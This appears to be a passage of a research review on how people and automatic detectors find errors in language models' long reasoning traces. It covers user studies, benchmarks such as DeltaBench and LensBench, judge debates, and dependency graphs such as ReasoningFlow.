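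Sixteen people from fields including finance, mathematics and biochemistry tried the software on two traces. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps. In one trace, about a baseball player's 1977 season, a participant followed the links back from the answer and found that the model had first recalled some statistics with the words "but I'm not sure". The model later repeated the figures as established fact without finding any new evidence for them. The participant also found that the model had dropped a line of reasoning about another player without making the comparison it needed.

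One participant could make sense of the flags only by reading the text behind them. Another said that working out the root cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning", and a third couldn't tell which steps were connected once many lines crossed. People liked the software, but it isn't clear that it helped them find more errors. No group did the same tasks with plain text, and the published user results include ratings and comments but no count of the errors people found.

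### Do people prefer the formats that help them?

Readers' ratings of a trace format may be a poor guide to how well it helps them find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared which formats people preferred with how well they found errors. They had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats and kept only problems where all six answers were correct. They then altered some of the solutions to contain one error each. Fifty participants looked for errors in a mixture of correct and altered traces, then chose the format they had found most helpful overall.

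In the table, a false alarm is a correct trace that the participant did not accept as correct. The last column covers altered traces in which the participant picked out a particular step.

| Format | What the reader sees | Chosen as most helpful | False alarms | Wrong step located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard I/O | a reply with no request for reasoning | 3 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 |
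| Self-consistency | several attempts and a majority vote | 0 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan-and-Solve | a plan, then its execution | 13 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 |
| Least-to-Most | a series of smaller problems | 11 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | a general template applied to the problem | 7 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

The other five participants saw no difference. Plan-and-Solve got the most votes, but people using it found the planted error only 57% of the time, compared with 95% for plain step-by-step reasoning. That gap is large enough to take seriously despite the small sample.

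The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. Lim and colleagues point out that Least-to-Most had the highest false-alarm rate, although participants most often said it made errors easiest to locate. But it had only three more false alarms than plain reasoning, which could easily be chance, and people located its errors almost as well as those in plain reasoning. The mismatch in preferences is also modest, since plain reasoning got only two fewer votes than Plan-and-Solve. The study gives good reason not to choose a layout by popularity, but less reason to think that structure generally makes checking harder.

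People who found the wrong step often didn't understand the mistake. Of the 21 who located the error in a plain trace, ten correctly named its type, such as a wrong calculation or a wrong premise. With Plan-and-Solve, none of the twelve who located the error named its type correctly.

The traces averaged fewer than four steps, so the experiment tested layout rather than length. Even with so few steps, participants disagreed about which one mattered most to the final answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Readers are unlikely to find it easier to agree about traces with hundreds of steps.

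### The time it takes, and what happens when researchers cut traces

Reading traces also takes a lot of time. A trace of 4,400 tokens is between the average lengths that Belkhiter and colleagues measured for MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 3,300 words, which would take about 14 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reading 1,000 such traces once would take about 230 hours, or nearly six 40-hour working weeks.

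The estimate is low because it assumes 240 words a minute, which is a speed for ordinary prose. Checking a derivation takes longer, and readers have to return to earlier steps when a trace backtracks. If three people read every trace, as in ProcessBench, the total would be almost 700 hours. Reading 1,000 AIME traces of average length once would take about 680 hours. The failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned earlier would take between four and five and a half hours each.

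Researchers can save time by showing annotators only part of each trace. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines how often models change their approach partway through a solution, and whether it helps. GPT-4o did most of the labelling, and six volunteers labelled twenty maths traces to check its judgments. The researchers cut traces off at 4,096 characters for both GPT-4o and the volunteers.

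The volunteers answered one yes-or-no question about each trace, whether it included a change in thinking. Pairs of them gave the same answer about 70% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.42, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o agreed much more closely with the volunteers' majority answer, at 0.79. Both figures are rough because there were only twenty traces.

At about four characters per token, 4,096 characters is roughly 1,000 tokens. The models in the main maths experiments could write at most 750, so the cut probably removed little or nothing. But d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also applied the same labelling procedure to DeepSeek-R1, which can write far more, and found changes of approach in about 5% of its MATH-500 traces. GPT-4o could not have counted any change past the limit, so the true share may be higher.

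For finding the cause of a wrong answer, such a cut could be worse than a smaller sample of whole traces. For the model that Belkhiter and colleagues measured, it would keep about a third of an average MATH500 trace and less than a tenth of an average AIME trace. It would keep the restatement of the problem and the first attempt at a solution, but remove later corrections and the final calculation. If someone cut the pens trace after step 3, an annotator would see the model get £6 for the pens and £4 for the change, and would reasonably blame the multiplication. They wouldn't see the correction in step 4 or the subtraction that produced the wrong answer.

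## Automatic error detectors tested against known errors

Reading 1,000 long traces takes people weeks, so researchers would like a program to find the errors. To test such a detector, they need traces in which the errors are already known. The detector marks parts of each trace as wrong, and the researchers compare those parts with the known errors.

Suppose a trace has 16 segments, and annotators have marked segments 5, 9 and 12 as wrong. A detector flags segments 5, 6, 9 and 13. Two of its four flags are right, so its precision is 50%. It found two of the three errors, so its recall is 67%. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 57%.

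### How people labelled DeltaBench

DeltaBench (He et al., February 2025) tests detectors on mistakes that reasoning models made on their own. QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote the traces for problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Automatic checks picked out traces that had probably reached a wrong answer, and people then labelled them. The 1,236 traces average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246.

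Annotators judged segments because the traces had too many steps to label one by one. GPT-4 formed the segments from text already split at blank lines, and any segment with more than 50 steps was split again.

For each segment, annotators recorded whether the model tried a new strategy, whether the segment helped reach the right answer and whether it contained an error. If they found an error, they noted the first wrong step, explained the mistake and wrote a correction. They also recorded whether the model reflected on its earlier work and, if so, whether the reflection was correct. Each trace had three annotators and two reviewers, and five more people made spot checks. Labelling cost about $15 per trace, or roughly $18,500 for the whole benchmark.

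The labels give a human estimate of how much of a long trace is useful. On average, 27% of segments were labeled redundant and 67.8% of reflections useless. The reflection figure doesn't measure only verbosity, because a reflection counted as effective only if it led to the right answer. A sensible check could count as useless if the trace went wrong elsewhere.

### The first results

He et al. tested two kinds of detector, LLM judges and process reward models. They prompted the judges to read a whole trace and list every segment with an error. Process reward models give scores instead of flags, so the researchers flagged any segment that scored more than one standard deviation below the mean for the whole benchmark.

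| Detector | Kind | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo-128k | judge | 37.4% | 57.2% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | judge | 35.4% | 49.9% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | judge | 32.5% | 36.5% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | process reward model | 35.0% | 30.3% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | judge | 32.7% | 29.2% | 28.4% |
| o1-preview | judge | 30.6% | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | process reward model | 29.4% | 28.2% | 26.4% |
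| Skywork-o1-Qwen-2.5-7B | process reward model | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

He and colleagues report macro-F1, which they calculated by averaging the F1 scores of individual traces. A trace in which the detector finds none of the errors scores zero. This is why GPT-4-turbo's F1 is 40.8%, lower than the 45% harmonic mean of its average precision and recall.

The best judge missed more than 40% of the wrong segments, and most of its flags were false alarms. Judges generally did best on calculation errors and worst on strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation and 23% on strategy.

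Reasoning models were no better at finding errors in traces than ordinary ones, partly because they didn't always do the task. The distilled DeepSeek models tended to answer the original question instead of criticising the trace, and o1-preview often assumed the trace was correct without checking it much. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models.

The judges' lead over process reward models depends on the cut-off, so it is less secure than it looks in the table. He and colleagues also tried flagging the segments with the lowest 5% of all rewards. This raised the F1 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to 46.5%, above that of the best judge. They regarded this as an overestimate because the rule forces the model to flag a fixed proportion of segments. But the cut-off used for the main results also came from the scores on the test traces, so it isn't neutral either.

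### Ranking segments instead of flagging them

He and colleagues also used a measure that needs no cut-off. HitRate@k takes the k segments with the lowest scores and asks how many of the errors are among them:

HitRate@k = |S_k ∩ E| / min(k, |E|)

Here S_k is the set of the k lowest-scoring segments and E is the set of wrong segments.

In the 16-segment trace, E contains segments 5, 9 and 12. Suppose a process reward model gives its lowest scores to segments 9, 3, 12, 7 and 14, in that order:

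- For k = 1, the model picks segment 9, which is wrong. The hit rate is 1/1, or 100%. Dividing by min(k, |E|) means that the model loses nothing for failing to find three errors with one pick.
- For k = 3, it picks segments 9, 3 and 12 and finds two errors. The hit rate is 2/3, or 67%.
- For k = 5, it adds segments 7 and 14 but finds no more errors. There are only three to find, so the hit rate is still 2/3.

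On DeltaBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 49.2% for k = 1, 69.1% for k = 3 and 83.1% for k = 5. Its ranking is useful, since choosing five of 16 segments at random would find 31% of the errors on average. Someone could read only its five lowest-scoring segments, about a third of an average trace, and usually see most of the errors. The weakest model, Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral-Data, averaged 65.3% for k = 5 but 9.0% for k = 1. Picking one of 16 segments at random would score 6% on average if one segment were wrong and 19% if three were.

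Short traces raise these averages, because any model scores 100% at k = 5 on a trace with five segments or fewer. HitRate@k also doesn't measure whether a detector would avoid flagging errors in a flawless trace, since some segments always score lowest, even when none contains an error.

### Does length itself make detection harder?

The judges did worse on longer traces. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, for instance, did well on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, but all the judges did markedly worse by 4,000 to 7,000 tokens. Process reward models' scores were low but about the same at every length. According to He and colleagues, the two kinds of detector differ because a judge has to process the whole trace and report all its errors at once, whereas a process reward model scores one segment after another.

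Problem difficulty could explain some of the drop. Models write more on hard problems, and a mistake in an Olympiad proof is harder to recognise than one in simple arithmetic, even if both traces are the same length.

F1 can also fall as traces get longer even if the judge is just as accurate on each segment, because each error comes with more correct segments that could be wrongly flagged. Suppose a judge catches 60% of wrong segments and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones, and every trace has one wrong segment. Its F1 would be 63% pooled over many four-segment traces, but 39% over many 16-segment traces. The effect would be smaller if longer traces had more errors.

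The process reward models provide some evidence against both explanations. They scored the same traces, so harder problems or rarer errors should have lowered their F1 too. But four of the six had an overall F1 of about 12% or less, which left little room to fall. The judges may well have had extra trouble with long text, but DeltaBench's results don't establish how much of the drop it caused. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) offers some support from another setting. It found that locating the first error got harder in longer agent records, though less so for frontier models.

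A better test would put the same mistake in a short trace and in a padded version of that trace, so any difference in detection would come from the added text.

### Newer judges on long traces

The 2025 DeltaBench scores are for models that developers have since replaced. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues tested newer judges for *Reasoning Jury*, using DeltaBench and Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems. The Hard2Verify solutions average about nine steps, of which about four are wrong.

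Their main measure is Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of recall and specificity (the share of correct steps that the judge leaves unflagged). Unlike ordinary F1, it doesn't automatically fall when errors are rarer. A judge that flagged steps at random would score at most 50%.

| Judge | Balanced F1 on Hard2Verify | Balanced F1 on DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7% | 58.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, best of three single runs | 69.3% | 55.7% |
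| gpt-oss-120b, three runs after a debate | 82.3% | 61.5% |

GPT-5.4 scored 83.9% on Hard2Verify, but on DeltaBench it did only about as well as the debating runs. These models scored not far above the best that random flagging could do on DeltaBench's long traces. The two benchmarks differ in subject and in how people divided and labelled the text, so length may not explain the whole gap.

On DeltaBench's original macro-F1, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.4%, less than three points above GPT-4-turbo's result from early 2025, a surprisingly small gain for a much stronger model. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues used a different prompt and left out ten traces, but the labels may also be limiting the score. DeltaBench doesn't mark mistakes that a model later corrected in its own trace, so a careful judge that flags one loses precision.

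A detector's score can depend heavily on the prompt. On the thirteen DeltaBench traces relabelled for *When the Chain Breaks*, GPT-5's F1 was 47.0% with the yes-or-no prompt mentioned earlier, but 4.4% with DeltaBench's own prompt, adapted from segments to sentences. The sample is small and the DeltaBench prompt wasn't designed for sentences, but the gap shows that a low score doesn't prove a model can't detect the errors.

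The prompt also affects which mistakes a judge makes. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested twelve error-finding prompts with gpt-oss-120b on 1,000 graded proofs. The model missed few errors but rejected more correct proofs with a prompt called "Extreme Skeptic", while it rejected very few correct proofs but missed many errors with a prompt to look for false lemmas.

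The debates in *Reasoning Jury* suggest that a single judge misses many errors it would find on another reading. Each juror first lists the faults it finds, with step numbers, severity and evidence. The jurors then argue about them under a moderator that sees the discussion but not the problem or the trace. When the jurors were three runs of the same model, they scored 13 points higher on Hard2Verify than the best single run, almost entirely through higher recall.

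A simple majority vote did much worse because jurors rarely flagged exactly the same step. Recall fell to between 38% and 63%, although 86% to 93% of the remaining flags were right. Pooling every juror's flags worked nearly as well as a debate, and better in two of the six juries tested.

### When the answer is right but the reasoning is not

Most traces in DeltaBench reached a wrong answer. A detector might do well on these by solving the problem itself, noticing that the trace's answer is wrong, and then looking for a step that could explain it. That shortcut fails when the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed, as in the FrontierMath traces where o3-mini-high relied on conjectures it hadn't proved.

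Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested detectors on 1,001 mathematics solutions with a correct answer and flawed reasoning. They made them from sound solutions in four ways:

- deleting information from the question that the solution still uses;
- deleting an essential step;
- shuffling the steps;
- replacing the argument with a circular one that simply asserts the answer.

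For comparison, they used sound solutions and solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. They gave all three sets to three process reward models and to Jev, a model that grades a solution as a whole. The four models caught 69.5% to 93.8% of the flawed solutions when the answer was wrong, but only 41.6% to 67.8% when the answer was right. The models usually detected circular arguments but caught only 18% to 49% of missing steps.

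Even the best of these results comes partly from flagging solutions indiscriminately. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 67.8% of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer, but it also rejected about 21% of the sound ones.

Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model trained to check steps would miss these flaws. It may give too little weight to the earlier text, so it passes a step that is fine in itself even though its premise is missing. Its training labels may also mark flawed steps as correct, because developers often label a step correct if a model can continue from it to the right answer, and a strong model can easily fill a gap or put shuffled steps in order.

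General reasoning models had similar trouble when used as judges. They solved at least 94.7% of the problems themselves, but marked down only between 25.2% (o1) and 83.4% (Claude Fable 5) of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer. A group of 195 people scored 74.5% on an easier subset, only about six points below their success rate at solving such problems. They also did little better than chance at spotting a missing step.

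It is debatable whether some of these solutions should fail. One problem asks how many trucks someone has if he has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution gives 20, citing an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks, but attributed to it an equation that it doesn't contain. Still, the solution correctly checks that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles, though it doesn't derive the answer.

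The main comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the final answer, because solutions with wrong answers contain different kinds of mistake from those with right answers. To isolate it, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added one to the final answer, changing nothing else. The models reversed between 50.5% and 87.3% of their verdicts. The final answer therefore strongly affects the verdicts, but a wrong answer is itself a new error, so some models may have rejected the solution for that alone.

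A related experiment altered the models' internal representation of the answer instead of the text. The judges' written evaluations then criticised the flawed reasoning more often, which suggests that a correct answer makes judges more lenient about the steps. However, another language model classified those evaluations, and it agreed with a human on only about three quarters of them.

All of these solutions are short, so length doesn't explain why detectors miss the flaws. Longer traces could make detectors more likely to take the shortcut of solving the problem again, because that may be easier than checking several hundred steps.

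### ReasoningLens and errors inserted on purpose

Sun and colleagues could choose what was wrong with each solution because they made the flaws themselves. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used the same approach for long traces in *ReasoningLens* (2026).

ReasoningLens is a tool for reading and checking traces. It splits the text at expressions such as "wait" and "alternatively", then uses a language model to group the pieces into larger blocks, such as a check or an intermediate answer. A reader can start with the outline and open any block for details. To look for errors, the tool works through the trace one part at a time, keeping compressed notes on earlier parts so it doesn't have to process the whole text at once. It can call external tools to check doubtful claims, and it suggests fixes for the errors it finds. It can also combine results from many traces into a profile of one model's tendencies.

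To test it, Zhang and colleagues built LensBench in three stages:

1. They collected long traces and used GPT-5.4 to remove any that already contained errors.
2. GPT-5.4 chose suitable places in the remaining traces and rewrote them to include an error.
3. People reviewed the results and discarded any trace in which the new text didn't fit or the error was ambiguous.

This left 130 traces. Zhang and colleagues ran ReasoningLens on them with five different language models. The table shows the strongest and weakest overall.

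| Type of error | Example | Precision, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Recall, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | F1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | F1, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | harmful content | 100% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 89.9% |
| Overthinking | repeated checks | 85.8% | 88.3% | 87.0% | 81.3% |
| Formal | wrong arithmetic | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 46.2% |
| Knowledge | wrong definition | 63.6% | 66.7% | 65.1% | 39.0% |
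| Logical | contradiction | 80.4% | 48.2% | 60.3% | 34.6% |
| All types | | 85.1% | 79.7% | 82.3% | 66.3% |

The overall F1 of 82.3% isn't comparable to the best early score on DeltaBench, which was about half as high. Safety problems and overthinking raise the LensBench average, but wrong answers usually have other causes. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed more than half of the logical errors, which are closer to what someone diagnosing a failure needs to find. Zhang and colleagues also report no results for a plain judge on the same traces, so it's unclear how much the notes and external tools helped.

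Some of the "clean" traces may also have contained errors. GPT-5.4 did the initial filtering, and in *Reasoning Jury* it was far from reliable on DeltaBench's long traces. If it missed a natural error, a detector that caught the error would score lower on precision.

### What inserted errors can show

The main advantage of inserting an error is that its position is known. Lim and colleagues inserted errors in their study of trace formats because they couldn't control where natural mistakes would appear in six versions of a solution. Knowing the position also helps distinguish where an error began from where it became visible, the problem that Wang and colleagues designed PRO to address. With a natural error, an annotator has to work out the origin and may get it wrong. Researchers can also insert as many errors of each type as they need, whereas natural errors are unevenly spread across types.

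An inserted error may not affect the later text as a natural one would. In one LensBench trace, the problem is to find the probability that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle, which is 1/4. GPT-5.4 inserted two errors. In segment 24, the integral of x from 0 to 1/2 becomes 1/4 instead of 1/8, which leads to a probability of 1/2. In segment 28, an incorrectly recalled formula leads to 5/8. The trace still ends with the correct answer, 1/4. A detector could flag the conflict between these results without checking the integral or the formula.

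Researchers can avoid this by inserting an error and letting a model write the rest of the trace. But *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models often repaired inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6. Lee and colleagues found that natural errors often do no harm either.

Inserted errors may also be easier to detect because of how researchers choose them. The LensBench reviewers kept only errors that a reader could identify from the trace and assign to exactly one category. By contrast, some of the natural failures in the FrontierMath review occurred because the model ran out of ideas, so no one could have reproduced them by altering a single sentence.

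Natural errors also tend to occur where a model's understanding is weak, and a judge may have the same weakness. DeepSeek-R1's poor results on its own traces fit this explanation. An error inserted into a problem that a model had already solved is less likely to involve a shared weakness, so a detector's LensBench score may overstate how well it would find natural errors.

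## Graphs of which steps depend on which

To explain the wrong answer of £3 in the pens example, a reader has to flag the £6 and then find which later steps used it. Several research groups record these dependencies as a graph. Each step is a node, and an edge from one step to a later one means that the later step uses, checks or replaces the earlier one. If no chain of edges leads from an error to the answer, the written argument for the answer doesn't rest on that error.

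For the pens example, the graph is:

- Step 1 (4 packs) uses the question.
- Step 2 (£6) uses step 1 and the price in the question.
- Step 3 (£4 change) uses step 2 and the £10 in the question.
- Step 4 (£8) uses step 1 and the price, and corrects step 2.
- Step 5 (£3 change) uses step 4 and the £10, and replaces step 3.

Following the "uses" edges backwards from step 5 leads to step 4, then step 1, then the question. This path skips steps 2 and 3, so the only wrong step on it is step 5. Step 2 also has an edge to step 4, because step 4 corrects it. A program that didn't distinguish this edge from the "uses" edges would follow it and attribute the error to the multiplication.

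### Premise graphs for short solutions

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, built graphs with a single kind of edge, from a premise to the step that needs it. A step's premises are the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to check it, so removing any one of them would make the step uncheckable. The method has three stages:

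1. A language model reads the solution up to a given step and lists that step's premises.
2. The model checks the step's mathematics on its own, then checks its logic against the premises alone, without seeing the rest of the solution.
3. A program follows the edges and finds steps that are valid in themselves but have a faulty premise. These are "accumulation errors", such as step 3 of the pens example.

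Hiding the irrelevant steps helped the checker find errors. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, Llama 3.1 70B recognised 12% of accumulation errors when given the full text and 57.5% when given only the premises it had picked out. With only the premises, it also raised more false alarms, accepting 89% of correct steps instead of 97%. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview, but when two of the researchers checked 71 samples, they disagreed with only four of its premise labels and five of its error labels.

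The test also supports the suspicion that inserted errors are easier to detect than natural ones. With premises, GPT-4o labelled 87% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with an inserted error, compared with 65% in solutions with natural errors.

Mukherjee and colleagues say the verbosity of language models makes solutions hard to check, but the solutions in their study average only 7.3 steps and hardly branch. A premise graph fits such solutions well, but it is less suited to a trace with backtracking because it can show that the £3 rests on the £8 but not that the £8 replaced the £6. It also can't represent a plan, a decision to check something, or a false statement assumed for the sake of argument.

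*The Weakest Link Tells It All* outlines how a model could handle corrections by deleting nodes from the graph as it reasons. Step 4 of the pens trace would then remove steps 2 and 3, and the graph would have no errors until step 5. This is only a theoretical extension, though, and the main analysis leaves out backtracking.

### ReasoningFlow's nodes and edges

ReasoningFlow, Lee and colleagues' scheme for long traces, keeps corrections in the graph and marks them with their own kind of edge. It has eight types of node for the model's text: reasoning, planning, reflection, fact, restatement, assumption, example and conclusion. A further label covers the question and anything else the user supplied. The 14 types of edge fall into four groups.

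| Group | Edge types | Typical link |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify | from a premise to a result, or from a plan to the step that carries it out |
| Plan | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack | from a result to the decision to check it, or from one plan to an alternative |
| Reflect | positive, negative, uncertain | from a statement to a remark about it, such as "This seems off" |
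| Validate | support, attack | from a statement to a later one that independently confirms or contradicts it |

In the pens trace, an "attack" edge would run from step 2 to step 4, and "infer" edges would run from step 1 to step 4 and from step 4 to step 5. The scheme also marks false suppositions, so an annotator can distinguish a proof by contradiction from a mistake.

Four of the researchers first labelled 31 traces by hand, with two people labelling each trace. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.89 on node types and 0.92 on edges. This is very high for such a detailed scheme, although sharing the same step boundaries made agreement easier.

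Lee and colleagues then had language models label 1,260 traces, with about 248,000 steps in total. The traces came from three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b) and two ordinary models working on AIME mathematics, GPQA science questions and debating topics.

An average QwQ trace on AIME has about 100,000 pairs of steps, so asking about each pair separately would be very expensive, and asking for the whole graph at once would require a very long reply. The pipeline instead queries the model once per step, or about 456 times for such a trace, to find which earlier steps lead into that step and by what kind of edge. The step's type also limits the possible edges. For example, only a reflection can receive a "positive" edge. The reported cost was about $2,600, or roughly $2 per trace, compared with $15 per trace for DeltaBench's human labels.

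Asking a model about pairs of steps can also give worse results. When Mukherjee and colleagues tried this on correct GSM8K solutions, GPT-4o's F1 for finding premises fell from 91% to 86%, partly because it marked indirect dependencies as direct. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* does label every pair, using a small model to reduce computation, and lists the need to label every pair as a limit on the method's use with long traces.

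### Checks and corrections in the graph

Readers can use the graph to count how often a model checks its work, and where. On average, the reasoning models checked an intermediate step 19.1 times per trace and a whole solution 6.1 times. Much of the correction therefore happens before the model has an answer to check, so a reader who looks only for "let me verify" after the first answer will miss most of it.

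A correction isn't strong evidence that the earlier step was wrong. Where a model explicitly contradicted one of its own steps, a judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements correct. If the judge is right, most of the original steps didn't need correcting. The replacements were still more useful, with 20% contributing to a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals.

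Expressions of doubt are a similarly weak guide to whether a step is correct. In the mathematics and science traces, 78% of the steps that a model commented on favourably were correct, compared with 66% of those it was unsure about and 46% of those it rejected. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.1 redo the labels for DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, the order was the same but the gap was much smaller, and 63% of the rejected steps were correct.

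### How many errors reach the answer

To find the errors, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge each reasoning step using only the question and the earlier steps within two edges of that step. They then classified each error by where it led. An error is "unused" if it doesn't connect to a conclusion, and "neglected" if it connects to a correct one. The remaining errors connect to a wrong answer.

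| Task and model | Errors found | Unused | Neglected | Connected to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, QwQ-32B | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| AIME, gpt-oss-120b | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| GPQA, QwQ-32B | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| GPQA, DeepSeek-R1 | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| GPQA, gpt-oss-120b | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |

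The headline figures of 79.6% unused, 6.0% neglected and 14.4% connected to a wrong answer are averages of the six rows, so the 61 errors in the third row count as much as the 3,398 in the fourth. Counting every error equally gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%. The paper also states that 32.8% of the errors that reached a conclusion were neglected. This is another average of six rates, so it differs from the 29% calculated from the headline figures (6.0 out of 20.4). Counting every error equally gives 35%. None of this changes the main finding, but about 95% of the errors come from GPQA, so the equal-count figures are weak evidence about mathematics.

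A neglected error is easiest to imagine on a multiple-choice test like GPQA. If the pens question offered only £2 and £7 as answers, a model that calculated £3 might choose £2 because it is closer. The answer would be correct even though the error had a path to it.

It is less clear whether reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in this respect. For Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model, only 34% of errors on AIME and 39% on GPQA were unused, which fits the idea that ordinary models rarely backtrack. But for DeepSeek-V3, the other ordinary model, the figures were 90% on AIME and 29% on GPQA. The paper's discussion describes ordinary models as having more unused errors on GPQA than on AIME, but DeepSeek-V3 had the opposite pattern.

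The graph rules out most errors as possible causes of a wrong answer but often leaves more than one. QwQ's 198 GPQA traces contained about 17 errors each. Of these errors, 382 connected to a wrong answer, and traces with any such errors had at least 1.9 on average. A path from an error to the answer shows that the error could have contributed, but not that fixing it alone would have made the answer right.

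The graph's shape also isn't enough to find most errors. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* trained a neural network to classify steps from the shape of the graph, without their text. The network recognised about two thirds of the redundant steps but only 7 to 8% of those containing a mistake. Redundancy depends on how a step relates to other steps, whereas a multiplication error is only visible in the text. ReasoningFlow therefore still needs a judge that reads each step. When the researchers checked 153 of the judge's flags, they considered 61% clear errors, 19% errors in some sense and 20% false alarms. They checked only flagged steps, so the number of errors the judge missed is unknown.

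### What a missing edge does

Suppose the model had never corrected the £6 and had given £4 as its answer. The multiplication error would reach the answer through the edge from step 2 to step 3. If the labelling model missed that edge, the error would count as unused, even though it alone caused the wrong answer.

A long chain gives the labelling model more chances to make this mistake. If the model finds each edge independently with 90% probability, and only one path connects an error to the answer, it finds the whole path 59% of the time when the path has five edges and 35% of the time when it has ten. Missing edges therefore tend to make errors, especially early ones, look harmless.

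The models that labelled the graphs missed edges. Compared with the researchers' own labels, the best model's F1 for edges was 0.646, even though it was given the human step boundaries. For 289 of the 1,260 traces, the connection to that model kept failing, so Lee and colleagues used a weaker model with an F1 of 0.583. They also report a much higher figure, 0.869, from a check in which a person edited the labels of 30 traces. But someone editing a model's graph is likely to leave doubtful edges alone, and the researchers expect that labelling from scratch would give lower agreement.

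A more direct test was to check 30 randomly chosen errors that the graph had classified as unused. Three (10%) were classified that way only because the graph was missing an edge. In 12 the model had switched to another approach, in ten it had corrected the step, in three it had rejected the assumption behind the step, and in two the step was irrelevant. The sample is small, but even if a quarter of all "unused" errors really had a path to the answer, about 60% of errors would still be unused. The conclusion that most errors in these traces don't feed into the answer therefore looks sound.

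The share of errors connected to a wrong answer matters most for error attribution, but it is much less certain, and two strong models disagreed about it by a factor of six. When GPT-5.1 relabelled DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, this share fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, and the neglected share rose from 3.7% to 9.2%. The unused share hardly changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%.

Extra edges cause the opposite problem. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that one wrong edge where two lines of reasoning merge can contaminate the final answer. ReasonDiag's false flags also spread along edges, and *When the Chain Breaks* reports one unbroken run of 98 flagged steps.

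### Measuring influence by changing the trace

All of these graphs describe dependencies that are visible in the text. For example, they record that step 5 of the pens trace uses the £8. They don't show what would have happened if an earlier step had been different.

For example, no "uses" edge connects the £6 in step 2 to the final answer. But if the model had multiplied correctly the first time, it would have subtracted 8 from 10 in step 3 and might well have got £2. It made the slip in step 5 only because it had to do the subtraction again. So step 2 could have influenced the answer without being part of the argument for it.

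Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure this kind of influence. Their main method goes back to the start of a sentence and lets the model continue from there 100 times. It compares the answers with those the model gives when the original sentence stays in place. Many of the new continuations begin with a sentence that means the same as the original, so the method keeps only those that begin differently. The influence of sentence S is then

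importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of final answers with S in place, and p(A′ | T ≉ S) is the distribution when the model instead writes a sentence T with a different meaning. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

In one example, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five base-16 digits at four bits each make 20 bits. This is wrong because the first digit, 6, is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. As the model pursues this idea, its chance of reaching the right answer falls. In sentence 13, it decides to convert the number to decimal instead, and the chance rises sharply. It gets 419,430, works out that this needs 19 bits, notices the conflict with 20, and later explains it by the leading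 zero in 0110, the four-bit form of the first 6.

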